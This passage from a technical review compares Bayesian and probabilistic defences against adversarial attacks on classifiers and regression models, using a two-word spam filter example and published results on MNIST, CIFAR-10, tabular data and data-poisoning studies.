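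A small example shows how the argument can fail. Suppose clean data contain only two inputs, A and B, in equal proportion. The attacker turns every A into B and leaves B alone, so p(B|A) = 1. Half of the observed Bs were originally A, so p(A|B) = 0.5. The two probabilities differ even though the clean densities are equal, as the argument requires, because B makes up half of the clean data but all of the attacked data.

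The defence doesn't depend on this step. Its final rule is to classify x' with the trained network as though it were clean. If the network gives the same label probabilities to x' and to every original that could have become x', any weighted average of those probabilities over the originals equals p(y|x', θ), so the third term is enough to justify the rule. Matching these probabilities is a reasonable aim for digits, since all the plausible originals of an attacked 2 should be 2s, but a poor one for the two-word filter. A message with both words may be legitimate or disguised spam, and those shouldn't get the same score.

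The paper checked how well training had equalised the densities. On MNIST digits under PGD, the average log density of clean and attacked test images differed by 2.204 for an undefended network, 1.763 after adversarial training and 0.070 with the four-term loss. This confirms that the penalty works, but it doesn't test whether clean and attacked images are distributed alike, because a network that gave every image the same density would have a gap of 0.

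The accuracy test used a small network with one hidden layer of 50 units, which the defender trained for five passes through the data. The curves show a clear advantage over adversarial training against both one-step attacks and PGD. But the new method differs from the baseline in both its random attacks and its two extra penalties, so the comparison doesn't show how much the uncertainty about the attacker contributed.

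The paper allows for uncertainty about θ by training with the Langevin method, which adds noise to every parameter update, and keeping several draws of θ. Gallego's thesis, *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), trains on equal numbers of clean and attacked examples and presents the draws as samples from the posterior given that mixed dataset. That interpretation is doubtful if the simulated attacks follow the gradient of the current network, because the attacked half of the data then changes whenever θ changes, whereas an ordinary posterior conditions on fixed data.

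### Two conditional distributions with no joint distribution

Ye and Zhu's *Bayesian Adversarial Learning* (2018) also wanted a full posterior. They objected that ordinary robust training prepares for a single estimate of the attacked data and may fail against a stronger attacker, so they put a distribution on the process that generates attacks. Their algorithm alternates between two players. Given an attacked dataset D̃, the learner draws parameters from

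p(θ|D̃) ∝ exp(−L(D̃; θ)) p(θ)

and, given θ, the attacker draws a new dataset from

p(D̃|θ, D) ∝ exp(L(D̃; θ) − α · c(D̃, D))

where L is the total loss, c is the cost of altering the clean data D, and α sets the importance of that cost.

This has the form of Gibbs sampling, a standard way to sample from a joint distribution by drawing each unknown in turn given the others. Gibbs sampling requires both conditional distributions to come from the same joint distribution, and Arce and colleagues prove that these don't. Any joint distribution that matches the learner's conditional distribution must have the form exp(−L(D̃; θ)) p(θ) g(D̃), where g doesn't involve θ. For a fixed θ, this form makes attacked datasets with a high loss less likely unless g compensates. To match the attacker's conditional distribution too, g would have to be proportional to exp(2L(D̃; θ) − α · c(D̃, D)), which involves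 θ.

The contradiction reflects the conflict between the players. A single joint distribution can't match both formulas, because the learner's makes pairs of parameters and data more probable when the loss is low, while the attacker's makes them more probable when it is high.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the method, had already complained that the paper didn't analyse the joint distribution, and called its gains over other methods slight. Statisticians found the same fault in a Bayesian version of generative adversarial networks, which also pits two players against each other. Xi'an, in *Bayesian GANs [#2]* ran the alternating scheme with one parameter for each player, about the simplest possible case, and it failed to converge.

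Such a scheme can still converge in other cases, for example when each player has only a few options, but the result would not be the posterior of any model that the defender has written down. Arce and colleagues limit their criticism to this formal point and accept that the algorithm might be useful in practice. Their own model avoids the problem by specifying the attack distribution first and deriving the likelihood from it, so the attacker and learner don't have conflicting formulas for the same joint distribution.

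### The Bayesian adversary

Ding and colleagues make only the attacker Bayesian. Their defender looks for a single θ that minimises the average loss under their Langevin attack distribution, where the constant γ sets how strongly the attacker favours high loss. The method approaches adversarial training as γ grows.

The average brings a complication of its own, because the attack distribution changes with θ. Ding and colleagues derive the gradient of the average loss F:

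∇F(θ) = E[∇loss] + γ · Cov(loss, ∇loss)

The first term is what a defender would get by simulating attacks and treating them as fixed data. The covariance term accounts for how the attacker responds when θ changes. Adversarial training can leave out such a term under the conditions of Danskin's theorem, but a method that averages over attacks must keep it.

Ding and colleagues' algorithm, Abram, keeps a population of perturbations that move by Langevin steps while θ moves by gradient steps. It uses the population to estimate both terms. They prove that an idealised version converges to the minimum, under assumptions that hold for certain simple problems but probably not for deep networks. A practical version reduces computation by assigning each perturbation in the population to a different training image.

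They compared this cheaper version with training on one-step attacks from a random starting point:

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one-step | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| MNIST, Abram | 99.3% | 95.9% |
| CIFAR-10, one-step | 55.6% | 43.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Abram | 65.4% | 11.2% |

Abram kept more clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and did slightly better against weak attacks, but Ding and colleagues conclude that it is weaker overall than the usual methods.

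The settings probably explain much of this. On CIFAR-10, the training attack could change each colour value by at most 0.063, but every Langevin step added noise with a standard deviation of about 0.35. After the algorithm had brought the result back within the limit, little of the gradient's direction can have remained. The defender was in effect training on random perturbations, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a network would learn from well-aimed Bayesian attacks.

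### Probabilistic Adversarial Training

Zhang and colleagues propose a different goal in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*. They want to raise a network's probabilistic robustness, which is the probability that it withstands a perturbation drawn at random from a chosen distribution around the clean image. Their theorem bounds this probability from below with a Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions, one centred on the clean image and one that favours high loss. After cancelling terms, the bound becomes

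probabilistic robustness ≥ 1 − E[loss] / ℓ

where the average is over the random perturbations and ℓ is the lowest loss at which the network can make an error. A wrong label requires the true one to have a probability of at most one half, so ℓ is at least log 2, or 0.69. If the average loss under random noise is 0.07, for example, the network withstands at least 90% of the perturbations.

The bound therefore favours training on random noise, which offers little protection against a deliberate attacker. Zhang and colleagues instead simulate attacks that tend to produce high loss, and correct for this by giving each attacked image a weight proportional to exp(−c₂ · loss). They prove that as the number of attacks on each image grows, the gradient converges to the one for plain noise, so in that limit the simulation affects only how the gradient is computed.

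Their practical algorithm departs from this theory. It simulates one attack per image, compares weights across a batch of 256 different images, and replaces c₂ = 0.42 with a much smaller constant, β = 0.001. Zhang and colleagues make the change because the original weights would nearly eliminate the hard images from training. For two attacked images with losses of 0.1 and 5, c₂ would give the easier image about eight times the weight of the harder one. With β, the weights differ by half a per cent, so the method is almost the same as ordinary training on simulated attacks.

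An appendix works out what the practical version optimises when batches are large. For each image it is

(1/λ) log E[exp(λ · loss)], with λ = c₂ − β

where the average is again over random noise. A λ near 0 gives the average loss, and a very large λ gives the worst loss. The practical method lies between the two, and the bound on probabilistic robustness still holds in a looser form.

This analysis assumes that the simulation samples correctly from the attack distribution, which is doubtful. The experiments used a Langevin step size of 0.3, which requires noise with a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.77, but Zhang and colleagues used 0.001. With so little noise, the simulation mostly climbs towards a nearby peak of the distribution, where the penalty for added distance would outweigh any further rise in the loss.

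To measure probabilistic robustness, they drew 100 random perturbations of each test image. The table gives their results at the largest scale of noise, alongside two baselines, adversarial training with PGD and a variant of it called MART:

| Dataset, network and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Random perturbations withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, PGD | 82.0% | 45.8% | 77.0% |
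| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, MART | 78.6% | 51.3% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, probabilistic | 82.4% | 32.5% | 80.6% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2, PGD | 49.6% | 24.0% | 59.0% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2, MART | 42.6% | 24.7% | 66.5% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2, probabilistic | 50.0% | 17.3% | 67.1% |

(CIFAR-100 has the same kind of photographs as CIFAR-10, in 100 classes. Several figures in the last column exceed clean accuracy, so they probably cover only images that the network labels correctly without noise.)

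The method withstands more random noise than either baseline and keeps good clean accuracy, but its accuracy under PGD attack is 7 to 13 percentage points lower than with PGD training. Zhang and colleagues regard this as the expected result of giving extreme cases less weight. This tradeoff may be good for a camera with a noisy sensor. But an attacker doesn't choose perturbations at random, so the PGD results are more relevant to adversarial data.

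They credit part of the gain to the weights. Removing the weights lowered the last figure in the table from 67.1% to 64.0%, but made no difference for the smaller network on the same dataset (59.8% either way). Weights that differ so little could hardly produce a gain of three points. The paper gives one figure per setting with no measure of spread, so variation between training runs is a likely explanation. Training is also slow, because each attack takes 100 steps, compared with 10 for the baselines. An epoch on CIFAR-10 takes about seven minutes on a current graphics card, so the full 100 epochs take nearly 12 hours.

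### Mixture, learned and one-step attacks compared

The main evidence for the robust posterior comes from Arce and colleagues, who maximised the Jensen bound with three of their attack distributions: the one-step gradient attack with added noise, the mixture and the learned generator. The classifier was a small Bayesian network with two convolutional layers. On MNIST digits, with changes of length up to 2, they obtained these results:

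| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, one step | Accuracy, 50-step PGD | Log loss, clean | Log loss, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 2.82 | 14.90 |
| One-step with noise | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 2.90 | 5.62 |
| One-step with noise, half clean | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 3.56 |
| Mixture | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 2.88 |
| Learned, half clean | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 4.64 |

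The mixture was best on every measure, even though all its gradient attacks take a single step and the hardest test attack takes 50. The learned generator did nearly as well without a hand-picked list of attacks. Including clean digits in training made a large difference to the one-step version's accuracy and log loss.

These defences are well calibrated on clean digits but poorly calibrated under attack. Under PGD, they all have a worse log loss than a uniform guess, which scores 2.3. The mixture's log loss of 2.88 is much better than the undefended network's 16.33, but if its correct predictions contributed little to that loss, its mistakes typically gave the true digit a probability below 1 in 10,000. A defender therefore shouldn't rely on the stated probabilities to flag successful attacks.

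The cost is modest. Training on the mixture took 4.7 milliseconds per batch instead of 2.5, and prediction takes no extra time.

Arce and colleagues also tested the method on three tables of numerical data, where the task is to predict a number. The figures are typical errors, so lower is better:

| Training | Wine, clean | Wine, PGD | Energy, clean | Energy, PGD | Houses, clean | Houses, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
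| None | 0.75 | 15.19 | 2.32 | 8.55 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Adversarial training | 0.76 | 6.46 | 2.41 | 6.26 | 0.31 | 1.69 |
| Mixture | 0.74 | 1.09 | 2.27 | 2.93 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Learned, half clean | 0.79 | 0.90 | 2.25 | 3.71 | 0.33 | 0.41 |

On wine quality and energy efficiency, both probabilistic defences removed most of the damage from attacks while barely worsening predictions on clean data. They also improved calibration. On the wine data, log loss under PGD fell from 149 without a defence to 1.8 with the mixture and 1.3 with the learned generator. The evidence for the defences is weak on California house prices. Under PGD, the mixture did worse than no defence at all, and the learned generator reduced the error by 0.02 but added 0.13 to the error on clean data. Both helped against a stronger attack with two objectives, under which the error was 0.76 without a defence, 0.63 with the mixture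 and 0.46 with the learned generator.

### How strong the baseline was

Arce and colleagues conclude that modelling uncertainty about the attacker makes a model more robust than adversarial training does. The comparison depends on a baseline that reached only 0.14 under PGD, and several signs suggest that this baseline was weak.

The baseline was trained on one-step attacks, mixed equally with clean digits. Standard adversarial training uses PGD and would have been the natural comparison, since the test also uses PGD. The baseline scored only 0.44 even against the one-step attacks it was trained on. It also lost nine points of clean accuracy, which the noisy version kept with the same share of clean data. Against attacks designed to make the model uncertain, the baseline scored 0.79, below the undefended network's 0.89. On the house prices, its error under PGD was about four times as large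 as with no defence. These results suggest that something went wrong in training or that the training attacks were much smaller than the test attacks.

One-step training can do far better on MNIST. The version that Ding and colleagues used as a baseline kept 98.9% accuracy under PGD with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, which can move an image a total distance of up to 2.8. The two tests use different attack limits and networks, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap between 98.9% and 14% is much larger than one would expect from those differences.

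The comparison between the baseline and the noisy one-step version is the most informative in the study, because Arce and colleagues present the two as the deterministic and random forms of the same attack. Adding the noise raised this network's accuracy under PGD from 0.14 to 0.67. The noise may have helped by preventing the network from fitting one exact perturbation per image, which is a general benefit of random training data and doesn't require an accurate model of the attacker. Training only on Gaussian noise would have helped to separate this explanation from the benefit of modelling the attacker accurately. Arce and colleagues define that attack distribution but give no results for a network trained only on it.

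MNIST and three small tabular datasets are also a narrow basis for a general claim. Digits are nearly black and white and easy to tell apart, and the tables have few enough columns that a handful of simulated attacks can cover most directions. Colour photographs are much harder to cover. On CIFAR-10, Abram and *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* both fell behind their baselines under PGD. Dong and colleagues reached 50% there, but they used a generator that searched directly for damaging perturbations.

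## Testing the defence against attackers it did not expect

Most experiments on probabilistic defences use a simulated attacker who behaves much as the defender assumes. The defender can test whether a defence would work against a different attacker by changing the attacker's behaviour, letting the attacker know how the defence works, checking the probabilities as well as the labels, and checking whether the training data is reliable.

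### Changing the attacker

In the two-word filter, the operator's value for q leads to one of three policies. Below 1/6, she blocks messages that contain only the spam word and delivers those that contain both words. Between 1/6 and 7/8, she blocks both kinds. Above 7/8, she blocks messages with both words and delivers those with only the spam word, because she expects the spammer to have disguised nearly all of his. The table shows the errors each policy would cause among messages with the spam word, per 1,000 messages of all kinds:

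| Operator's value for q | Spammer never adds the word | Adds it half the time | Always adds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/6 | 50 | 170 | 290 |
| Between 1/6 and 7/8 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Above 7/8 | 300 | 180 | 60 |

An operator who assumes common knowledge sets q to 0 or 1. She makes the fewest errors if she is right and five or six times as many if she is wrong. An operator who sets q in between makes 90 errors whatever the spammer does. All 90 are legitimate messages that she blocks, so this policy suits her only if blocking a legitimate message is about as bad as letting spam through.

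Naveiro and colleagues ran a test of this kind on ACRA by changing the spammer's beliefs about how likely the filter was to block each version of his message. In one experiment, they drew his beliefs from beta distributions centred on the operator's assumed values, and varied the spread. In another, they added a uniform random error to each assumed value. They compared ACRA with a common-knowledge filter, which treated the assumed values as exact.

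When the spammer's beliefs were close to the assumed values, the common-knowledge filter did about as well as ACRA with a narrow distribution, and ACRA with a wide distribution did worse. When his beliefs were further from those values, the common-knowledge filter lost more accuracy than ACRA did. For every combination of actual and assumed spread, ACRA's accuracy stayed above 89% in the first experiment and above 87% in the second. The second experiment is the fairer test because its errors don't come from the family of distributions that ACRA assumes.

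Both experiments were still fairly easy tests of the defence. The spammer's estimates were centred on the operator's values, so he was never wrong in a consistent direction, and he could still add only one word. Random errors also weaken him by leading him to choose less effective words. A harder test would use a spammer who can add three words, or one who consistently underestimates the filter.

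A crude attacker model may be no better than having no model. Gallego and colleagues compared AB-ACRA with a defence that treated every program that differed from the received one by one feature as an equally likely original. On attacked data, AB-ACRA classified 66% of programs correctly, while the crude defence classified 52% correctly, the same as the undefended classifier. Half the programs in the dataset were benign and arrived unaltered, but the crude defence always excluded the received program from the possible originals. As in the spam test, AB-ACRA's distributions were centred on the attacker's true values.

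The defender can also change the attack's goal. Arce and colleagues tested their defences on building-energy data with ordinary PGD, and with a version that spends half its steps on causing an error and half on raising the model's uncertainty. The figures are typical prediction errors:

| Defence | PGD | PGD with two goals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.55 | 9.73 |
| Trained on the mixture of attacks | 2.93 | 4.69 |
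| Trained on learned attacks, half clean | 3.71 | 5.91 |
| Weighted sum, offline | 2.98 | 3.18 |
| Weighted sum, online | 3.19 | 3.17 |

The mixture was the best defence against the first attack, PGD, but clearly worse than either weighted sum against the second. A defender who had tested only with PGD would have chosen the wrong defence for the second attacker.

### An attacker who knows the defence

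Suppose the operator of the two-word filter sets q = 0.5 and blocks every message with the spam word. The spammer sends a few test messages and learns that adding the harmless word no longer helps. Adding it takes some effort, so he stops. The operator sees that spam now arrives unaltered, so she sets q = 0 and starts delivering messages with both words again. The spammer discovers this and goes back to adding the harmless word. If she then raises q to 1, she delivers messages with only the spam word, and his unaltered messages get through.

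Each update is accurate for the latest mail, but once the spammer has reacted, the defender makes 290 or 300 errors per 1,000 messages. If she had kept q at 0.5, she would have made 90. The spammer adapts to her filter, so an attack rate she measures under one filter may not hold under the next.

A fixed attack distribution can therefore be useful even when it is wrong. With q fixed at 0.5, the filter's policy gives the informed spammer no reason to add the word, so he never does, and the true rate is 0. The filter then assigns a spam probability of 70% to messages with both words, although only 25% of them are spam. A fixed distribution fails when the resulting filter leaves the spammer a profitable alternative, as happens with both q = 0 and q = 1.

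Dalvi and colleagues stopped after one move by each side, and Naveiro and colleagues leave learning from repeated play to future work. The two-word filter shows some of what such learning would have to handle.

To begin with, the operator doesn't see the originals. If she can label the spam that arrives, she can measure how much of the spam containing the spam word also contains the harmless one. The expected share is

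(0.05 + 0.60q) / 0.65

so a share of 54% implies that q is about 0.5. This estimate is only as good as her figures for clean mail.

A simple Bayesian update would also react slowly. Suppose she could tell which messages the spammer had altered, started with a uniform prior on q and had seen 1,000 that he had not altered. He could then send about 200 altered messages in a row before her estimate rose above 1/6. She could give old messages less weight, but then he would need fewer messages to mislead her.

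She would do better to update her beliefs about his costs and then predict q again for each filter she considers. When she blocks both versions of a message, any spammer with a positive cost leaves the message unchanged. She therefore can't infer from his stopping whether his cost is high or low, and her distribution for it stays between 0 and 0.8. If she started delivering messages with both words, he would gain at least 0.2 by adding the harmless word, so she should expect him to add it every time. She should therefore keep blocking, whereas updating q directly implied that she should stop.

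For a model with gradients, a fully informed attacker follows the gradient of whatever the whole defence outputs. Mistakes in this step had inflated the results for diffusion purifiers, and *Attacking Bayes* found the same problem in studies of Bayesian neural networks, which average their predictions over many draws of the parameters. Earlier work had reported high accuracy on MNIST under 40-step PGD. The re-evaluation corrected the attacks and obtained very different figures:

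| How the parameters were sampled | Reported accuracy under PGD | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, slow but accurate | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference, a faster approximation | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The original code applied softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, twice. Very large scores also caused numerical overflow, which set the gradient to zero for many images and left the attack with no direction to follow. The code also averaged the gradients of the separate draws, when it should have used the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. Suppose one draw gives the true label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.01. The correct gradient puts 99% of the weight on the first draw, which still resists the attack, whereas a plain average gives half the weight to the second, which the attack has already fooled.

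*Attacking Bayes* recommends watching the size of the gradient throughout the attack and enlarging the permitted change to the input until the model fails. If the model doesn't fail even under very large changes, the tester should suspect a problem with the gradient. She can also fix a few draws of the parameters and attack the resulting model as an ordinary network.

Full knowledge may sound like an unfair advantage, but partial knowledge can be nearly as useful to an attacker. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, imagined a winery that reports slightly false measurements to a rating agency. The agency's Bayesian network values a certain wine at about 1.4, and the winery wants a valuation of 3. With changes of length up to 0.5, these attackers missed the target by the following amounts:

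| What the winery knows | Distance from the target |
|---|---|
| Everything | close to 0 |
| The training data but not the network's design | close to 0 |
| The 7 most informative of the 11 measurements | 0.43 |
| A third of the training data | 0.73 |
| The 7 least informative measurements | 1.36 |

### Checking the probabilities

A defence can choose the right label but give it the wrong probability. The two-word filter with q = 0.5 gives a message with both words a 70% probability of being spam. If the spammer adds the word 20% of the time, the true probability is 53%, and if he adds it 90% of the time, it is 80%. Blocking is the better choice in all three cases, so the operator can't tell from the filter's accuracy that q is wrong. She can find the error with a calibration check, in which she collects the messages that the filter gave a probability of about 70% and counts how many were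 spam.

Log loss can reveal a similar problem. On unaltered building-energy data, the study of defences by Arce and colleagues gives these results, with lower figures better in both columns:

| Defence | Typical error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.32 | 0.64 |
| Trained on the mixture of attacks | 2.27 | 1.50 |
| Weighted sum, online | 2.96 | 6.09 |
| Weighted sum, offline | 2.85 | 30.52 |

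On clean data, the mixture's error is no higher than the undefended model's, but its log loss is more than twice as high. The offline version has a slightly smaller error than the online one but five times the log loss. A defender who needs only a single predicted value might accept either version, but the offline one shouldn't be used to set a safety margin from the predicted uncertainty.

She should also measure false alarms on unaltered data, since in many applications most inputs are clean. In the two-word filter, raising q from 0 to 0.5 increases the number of blocked legitimate messages from 30 to 90 per 1,000, even when nobody is attacking.

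If the defence samples possible originals, the sampler may be faulty even when the attacker model is right. Simulation-based calibration tests for this:

1. Draw a clean input x and simulate an attack on it to get x'.
2. Give x' to the sampler and draw, say, 99 possible originals.
3. Count how many of the 99 are smaller than the true x. (For an image or a message, compare a single number such as average brightness or word count.)
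4. Repeat many times. If the sampler is correct, every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely.

In the one-dimensional purification example, the correct posterior has a variance of 0.2, but DiffPure's extra noise raises the variance of its draws to 0.36. The draws are too spread out, so the true original falls near their middle too often and the counts cluster around 50.

An exact sampler passes the test even if the attack model is wrong about the real attacker, because the defender generated the test data from that same model. If the real attacker always adds 0.5, for example, the sampler still passes, but about 98% of the originals he alters lie below the centre of the posterior it samples. The defender can discover this by repeating the count with attacks that someone else designed, using inputs whose originals she knows.

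### Attacks on the model's uncertainty

Some researchers hoped that Bayesian neural networks would be inherently robust to attacks. Parameter samples that give similar predictions on ordinary inputs might give different predictions on attacked ones, and the defender could use the resulting uncertainty to detect the attack.

*Attacking Bayes* tested uncertainty-based detection on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. The test discards the most uncertain images first and averages the accuracy on the remaining images over many cut-offs. A perfect detector would score about 87.5%, random discarding 50%, and a detector that discards all the clean images first 12.5%. The attack first changed the predicted label and then lowered the network's uncertainty. On MNIST, the network sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 60%, and three networks with faster approximations scored between 18%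 and 27%. Those three scored below 40% even against an attack designed only to change the label, so they were often more certain about attacked images than about clean ones.

A related test mixed digits with pictures of clothing, which a digit classifier should reject. The attacker altered only the clothing images, to raise the network's confidence in its predictions for them. The filter then kept the clothing and discarded the digits. Average accuracy fell from about 84% to between 15% and 20% with the faster approximations, and to 47% with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

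Arce and colleagues study evasion attacks with two kinds of target. One is a single summary of the prediction, such as its mean or entropy. The other is the whole predictive distribution, which the attacker tries to bring as close as possible to one he has chosen. In one example, an attack of the second kind raised the network's predicted probability that a wine would score above 7.5 for quality from almost zero to over 90%.

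They also attacked a digit classifier whose uncertainty was supposed to separate digits from letters. Changes of length 0.5 made the uncertainty nearly useless for this. It was easier to make the network uncertain about digits than certain about letters, probably because moving an image towards the boundary between two classes is enough to make the network uncertain. If a person reviews the uncertain cases, an attacker may therefore find it easier to overload the reviewer with ordinary digits than to get a letter accepted without review.

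Such attacks are limited in a linear model with constant noise, because altering the input can't change the noise. An attacker can only increase the part of the predictive variance that comes from uncertainty about the model's parameters, by moving the input away from the training data. With plenty of data, this part is small, so there is little to exploit. Even with only ten observations, an attack that aimed to quadruple the variance did not reach that target.

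The results are strong evidence against the claim that Bayesian neural networks are inherently robust. The posterior p(θ|D) describes uncertainty about which parameters fit the clean data. It contains no information about an attacker, who can search for inputs on which most parameter draws make the same mistake, so averaging over θ doesn't replace an attack distribution. Better inference helped somewhat, since Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave the best scores in both MNIST detection tests. But *Attacking Bayes* could run it only on a network with about 100,000 parameters, so its effect on larger networks is unknown.

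### When the training data aren't clean

Both ACRA and AB-ACRA learn p(x) from training data assumed to be untouched. An attacker who can edit those records can change which originals look plausible before sending any altered inputs.

Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, show how little editing this may require. Their attacker never invents a record. He gives each true record a weight wᵢ, which is 0 if he deletes it, 1 if he leaves it alone and 2 if he copies it once. The victim then computes

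p(θ|w, D) ∝ p(θ) ∏ p(xᵢ|θ)^wᵢ

The attacker knows the data and the model, and he chooses the weights that bring this posterior closest to one he prefers, within a limit on the number of changes.

One test used a trial of microcredit among 16,560 businesses in Mexico. The original data gave an average effect on profit of −4.71, with a 95% interval that just included zero. After the attacker made 20 deletions and copies, the estimate was 6.28 and the interval ran from 0.02 to 12.43, which would give a policymaker a reason to expand the programme that the original data did not.

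Another test used 404 records of house prices in Boston. Changing about 7% of the records moved the estimated effect of an extra room from 3.2 to 0.8 and left the effect of a house's age almost unchanged. An analyst who checked the other coefficients would find nothing odd. The attacker also chose similar records when the victim used a different prior, so the attacker may not need to know the prior.

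Every record that remains is genuine, so searching for strange ones is unlikely to help. Removing duplicates doesn't solve the problem either. Carreau and colleagues point out that real datasets contain legitimate duplicates and that an attacker can attack using only deletions. The two-word filter is an extreme case. It can distinguish only four kinds of message, each with one of two labels, so removing duplicates would leave at most eight records and destroy the word frequencies.

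These experiments attacked regression models, and none of them poisoned the p(x) of a working defence. The two-word filter suggests how much poisoning might be needed. If the operator had learned her frequencies from 1,000 messages, then with q = 0.5 the attacker would have to delete or copy 81 of them to make her deliver messages with both words. With q = 0.2, nine would be enough, because the decision is much closer. A defender can make the same calculation for her own data. If a few changes would reverse an important decision, she needs to know who could have edited the records.

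### Several attackers, random faults and false alarms

Naveiro and colleagues and Gallego and colleagues both leave multiple attackers, accidental changes and attacks on legitimate inputs to future work. The defender can handle all three with a mixture, as she can for several attack methods. Each component is now a source of change, weighted by its share of the inputs with a given label, such as each spammer's share of the spam. A single average can mislead if spammers share software and all switch tactics on the same day, so the defender should test against each attacker separately as well as against the mixture.

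Random faults are one source of altered messages. Unlike a spammer, a faulty mail server also changes legitimate messages, so the defender has to include faults under both labels. Otherwise, a filter that treats alteration as evidence of spam will block good mail that a server has damaged. Allowing for faults also helps when a spammer adds two words and the defender expected at most one, because a small probability of accidental changes keeps the true original in the sum over possible originals.

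Attacks meant to cause false alarms are harder because they interact with other attacks. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 messages are legitimate and contain only the harmless word, and a competitor inserts the spam word into half of them. The spammer still disguises half of his messages. Now 140 spam messages and 210 legitimate ones arrive with both words.

An operator who doesn't know about the competitor still calculates a spam probability of 70% and blocks all 350 messages. If she accounts for him, the probability falls to 40% and she delivers them, including the disguised spam. This gives the spammer a reason to disguise every message. The number of spam messages in the group then rises to 260 and the probability to 55%, so blocking becomes the better choice again. Testing against one attacker at a time would not reveal how the two attackers together affect the operator's decision.
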